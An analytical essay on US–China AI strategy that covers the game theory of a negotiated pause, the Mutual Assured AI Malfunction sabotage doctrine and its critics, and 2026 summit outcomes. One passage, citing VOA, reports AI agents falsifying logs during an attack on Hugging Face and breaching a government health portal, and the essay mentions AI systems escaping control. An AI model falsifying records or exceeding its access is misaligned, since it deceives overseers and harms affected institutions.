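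Rodriguez and Cox (2026), in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, report that Plan A's authors see a 5–20% chance of something like it happening. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even if it does. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, cites a range of 3–15% from individual authors and notes that they see a 48% chance of the agreement collapsing or being seriously weakened within ten years. He objects that a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political change that the policy needs.

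The main alternative, Plan S, is the halt proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would stop dangerous advances while leaving today's AI applications available. Plan A argues for limited progress instead, because a complete halt would probably collapse within a decade or so. It concedes that Plan S would be better if the deal were stable and more capable AI did little to help with safety.

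### How much would an early pause have to achieve?

Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo now favors regulating American companies first and then inviting China to match the rules. He argues that this would slow China too, because much of its progress follows American work, an assumption also made in Gan's model. A short pause might therefore reduce the American lead by less than the length of the pause.

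Suppose a negotiated slowdown is worth 30 to the United States, relative to continuing the race. If Washington negotiates without pausing, it has a 10% chance of getting a deal, so talking alone is worth 3. A three-month pause costs 6 if China keeps racing and nothing if China agrees to the slowdown. If *p* is the chance of a deal after the pause, pausing is better when

30*p* − 6(1 − *p*) > 3,

or when *p* is above 25%. The pause has to make a deal two and a half times as likely.

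An American pause in AI training could bring China to agree to restraint if Chinese leaders concluded that a government seeking dominance would not have paused, because it would be giving up time it meant to use against them. But China would need to confirm that training had stopped everywhere, including in secret government projects. A pause would also be less convincing if American companies used it to build more data centers, or if they had needed to stop anyway, as OpenAI did in September.

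A reliable Chinese government would match a pause if it believed the pause was real. An opportunistic one would do better to keep Washington talking while Chinese companies caught up. If it stretched the pause to nine months at the same loss per month, the total loss would be 18, and *p* would have to exceed 44%. Lifland's fallback takes effect when China seems determined to race, but an opportunistic government would try hard to avoid giving that impression. Washington could limit the damage by announcing an end date and extending the pause only if China did something that would hurt a government planning to cheat, such as letting inspectors choose which sites to visit.

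### Amodei's objection

Amodei rejects a pause because he believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that careful developers can make it safe. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they could not.

His first reason is strong if China is an opportunist, or if nobody can check whether it is one, because a long American pause would then give away the lead and gain nothing. It is weaker against the AI Futures Project's proposal, in which the United States resumes if China keeps racing. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi reads this reason as an objection to a pause that China doesn't join, and thinks the American lead is large enough to make even that risk manageable. He wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if everyone took part. Chinese officials would learn from the answer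 whether Anthropic wants mutual restraint or mainly wants to stay ahead.

Amodei supports talks with China. He wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls, and he welcomed the two governments' plan for an incident hotline. But he is unwilling to give up the US lead before China has agreed to anything. His promise to stop does little to reassure Beijing, because it depends on what Anthropic believes, and an opportunist could make the same promise and never announce that it had changed its mind.

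### Threatening to sabotage the winner

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, propose a deterrence strategy called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a state tries to dominate the others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. The expectation of sabotage is meant to deter every state from trying. Today, such a threat would restrain the United States most, because it is ahead in AI.

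Sabotage could escalate in steps. Spies would first find out what a rival was building. Insiders or hackers might then secretly corrupt a training run. If that failed, a state could openly launch a cyberattack on a data center's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the site. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think bombing would probably be unnecessary. They argue that something like MAIM already exists, because large AI projects are easy to damage and no major power would accept another gaining permanent control over it.

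Their main example of a project that crosses the line is "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with little human involvement and quickly build much more powerful successors. To deter such a project, rivals have to recognize it in time, be able to stop it and be willing to try. They also have to leave alone a state that doesn't cross the line. Schelling stressed this last condition in his work on coercion, because threatening to attack a country if it advances won't restrain it if it expects to be attacked anyway.

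Suppose a successful bid for dominance is worth 100 to a state and a sabotaged bid is worth −20. Holding back is worth 30 if rivals leave the state alone and −20 if they attack it. If sabotage stops a bid with probability *s*, a bid is worth 100(1 − *s*) − 20*s* on average.

| Chance of being attacked despite holding back | Value of holding back | Chance of stopping a bid needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
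| 0% | 30 | 58% |
| 25% | 17.5 | 69% |
| 50% | 5 | 79% |

These chances cover every step from detection to damage. If rivals notice nine bids in ten, respond to nine in ten of those and stop the project in 70% of attempts, they stop only 57% of bids. That is not quite enough to deter a state even when complying is completely safe. A state that fears being attacked by mistake even if it complies is much harder to deter.

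Mistaken attacks may be common. In Patell and Guest's earlier example, a state would start a preventive conflict, at a loss of 20, if it saw more than a 10% risk of losing 200 to a dominant rival. If the attack had only a 70% chance of working, it would still be worthwhile once the risk exceeded about 14%. Near that threshold, six out of seven targets would not have harmed the attacker.

### What the critics say

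Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that the main difficulty with deterrence is detection. Satellites can find a large data center, but they can't see a better algorithm that lets a rival pull ahead without more chips. Governments could miss a real attempt to build superintelligence or attack a harmless project. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that rivals need a clearer red line at an earlier stage of development, because once AI is rapidly improving itself, a government may have too little time to confirm what is happening and act.

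Other critics doubt the threat itself. In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether states could count on sabotage to stop a determined rival. A developer can keep copies of its models and spread its work across several sites, so an attack may only delay it. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), RAND researchers dispute the comparison with nuclear weapons. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state would have to strike first, against a project that has not yet hurt anyone.

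An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that deterrence fails in what Tan called the suicide region, where each side would rather deploy an unsafe system than come second. This is another problem for MAIM, because a state that expects sabotage has a further reason to hurry. But the argument assumes that neither side can stop the other in time, which advocates of MAIM deny.

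Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered several of these criticisms in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They argued that deterrence can work without a perfectly precise red line and that states can learn a good deal about one another's projects through espionage. They also compared MAIM with the alternatives, which have serious problems too. Choussat and Khoja's later point that AI companies keep few secrets supports the argument about espionage. The argument about red lines is harder to defend. An uncertain red line may make a cautious state stop sooner, but it also leaves that state unsure how to avoid an attack.

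The original proposal includes some safeguards against this. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centers far from cities and agree on ways to distinguish ordinary AI services from dangerous projects. Inspections could help states make that distinction. With such agreements, MAIM starts to resemble an arms-control deal enforced by sabotage.

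### How threats can undo reassurance

A state under threat will try to protect itself, perhaps by hiding its data centers, moving them underground or spreading its chips among many sites. Each step also makes a breakout easier, so the rival may mistake self-defense for cheating. Inspectors could settle whether the state is cheating, but they might also show the rival what to attack, as Saddam Hussein feared in Iraq.

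The threatening state also has to prepare, by breaking into its rival's networks in advance. The rival can't easily tell whether the intruders mean to sabotage a dangerous project or to steal its models and overtake it. AI systems that escape control also make it harder to tell who is behind an attack. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that OpenAI's agents falsified logs during the attack on Hugging Face, and that another of its agents breached an Australian government health portal. If something similar happened to a Chinese data center, Beijing might suspect the American government.

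Threats also make concessions harder to interpret. If China slowed down because it feared sabotage, Washington would learn that the threat had worked, but not whether China would keep a deal once its data centers were better defended. Beijing would have the same problem interpreting an American concession made for fear of Chinese sabotage.

A government can avoid some of these problems by attaching a clear promise to its threat. Chip export controls, for instance, give China little reason to hold back if they will stay in place whatever it does. Offering to relax them in return for inspected limits on training would reward restraint, but an opportunist would get better chips if the inspections failed. Plan A handles the threat of destruction by having both sides agree to it in advance and limiting it to equipment built under the deal.

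Harsh language alone can spoil an offer. In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to a Singaporean newspaper, Lorenzo Falcucci objects that Amodei calls China a "grave danger" while expecting it to negotiate. Falcucci cites a study in which hostile descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against a common threat. He acknowledges that the study looked at ordinary people, not the leaders who would decide. He would rather emphasize what both countries stand to lose.

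### When a company seems to speak for its government

Chinese commentators treated Amodei's September essay as part of American policy. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the state-run newspaper *Global Times* described his plan as an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American "monopolistic hegemony". Amodei had offered to slow down, but he had also asked Washington to keep advanced chips from China and maintain America's lead. A suspicious reader in Beijing could reasonably give more weight to those requests, since granting them would disadvantage China whether or not Anthropic slowed down.

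The American government rejected the part of the essay that might have reassured China. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that President Donald Trump opposed a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". If Beijing believed that Anthropic spoke for Washington, it would see the essay as an attempt to hold China back. It would learn nothing about whether the United States would accept restraint if it thought the company spoke only for itself.

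CSET points out that a company's interests may conflict with its home country's, and that commitments are more credible when government and company leaders send compatible messages. It suggests that governments include such signals in tabletop exercises and talks with rivals, so each side can learn how the other interprets them. A pause ordered by the president would avoid much of this ambiguity. It would also be more informative coming from an administration that had publicly refused to slow down, because it would be more surprising.

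### What Washington and Beijing have done

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI at the White House in late September 2026. Before the meeting, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). Xi said that AI must always remain under human control. The summit produced no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026), but the governments announced a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents.

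Their announcements, both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differed slightly. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using Trump's preferred name for AI, and said the next exchange would take place by November. The Chinese State Council called them an AI dialogue and said the exchange would take place in November. The channel did not yet have a start date, and the governments had not said which incidents they would report or what information they would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

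On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue included no commitment to slow development.

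Six days later, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on advanced chips. The new rule also covered overseas data centers where Chinese companies could rent computing power. The administration had domestic reasons to act, because the rule came during an American scandal over alleged chip smuggling, but the timing surely didn't make the administration look more conciliatory. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury, whose secretary led the talks with China, helped write the rule.

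Trump and Xi met on November 19. Bessent said afterward that they had agreed to involve humans in any military decision made with AI and not to begin any major military operation without a person taking part. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. China's account was more general. The state news agency Xinhua said Xi had called on both countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

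Trump reportedly said that he and Xi both wanted regulations, but he also declared that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. Bessent said American labs had to stay ahead because that was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The article's account of his remarks does not mention a separate session of the dialogue.

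| Act | Main cost | Did it limit AI development? |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Embarrassment, if a country reports its own failures | No |
| Exchange of testing methods | Some technical knowledge | No |
| Human role in military decisions | A military option, if the countries comply | No, only one use of AI |
| American chip controls | Lost sales for American companies | They restricted China's access to computing power |

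The chip controls were the most expensive of these acts, but they are evidence that Washington will pay to stay ahead, rather than that it would stop developing AI. Bessent said China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced it could buy under license, because it was trying to develop its own. That choice probably slows Chinese developers for now, but it will make China less dependent on the United States and therefore harder to restrain later. By early December, neither government had announced a limit on its own AI development in return for the other's actions.

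The promise about military decisions could matter in a crisis, but an opportunistic state could make it as easily as a reliable one. Nobody has explained how either country would check the other's command systems, and because the promise is unwritten, a government that broke it could dispute what it had agreed to.

The incident channel might become more informative if the two governments use it. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both would first have to require their companies to report serious incidents and then agree on which ones to pass on. A country that promptly reported an accident its rival didn't know about would expose a weakness for the sake of future cooperation, and a state planning to exploit the other would be less inclined to do that. Such a report would be a small step of the kind Kydd recommends, though probably too small by itself to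 distinguish a reliable government from an opportunist.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the current relationship allows. The United States is ahead, but China is near enough to believe it can catch up. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.
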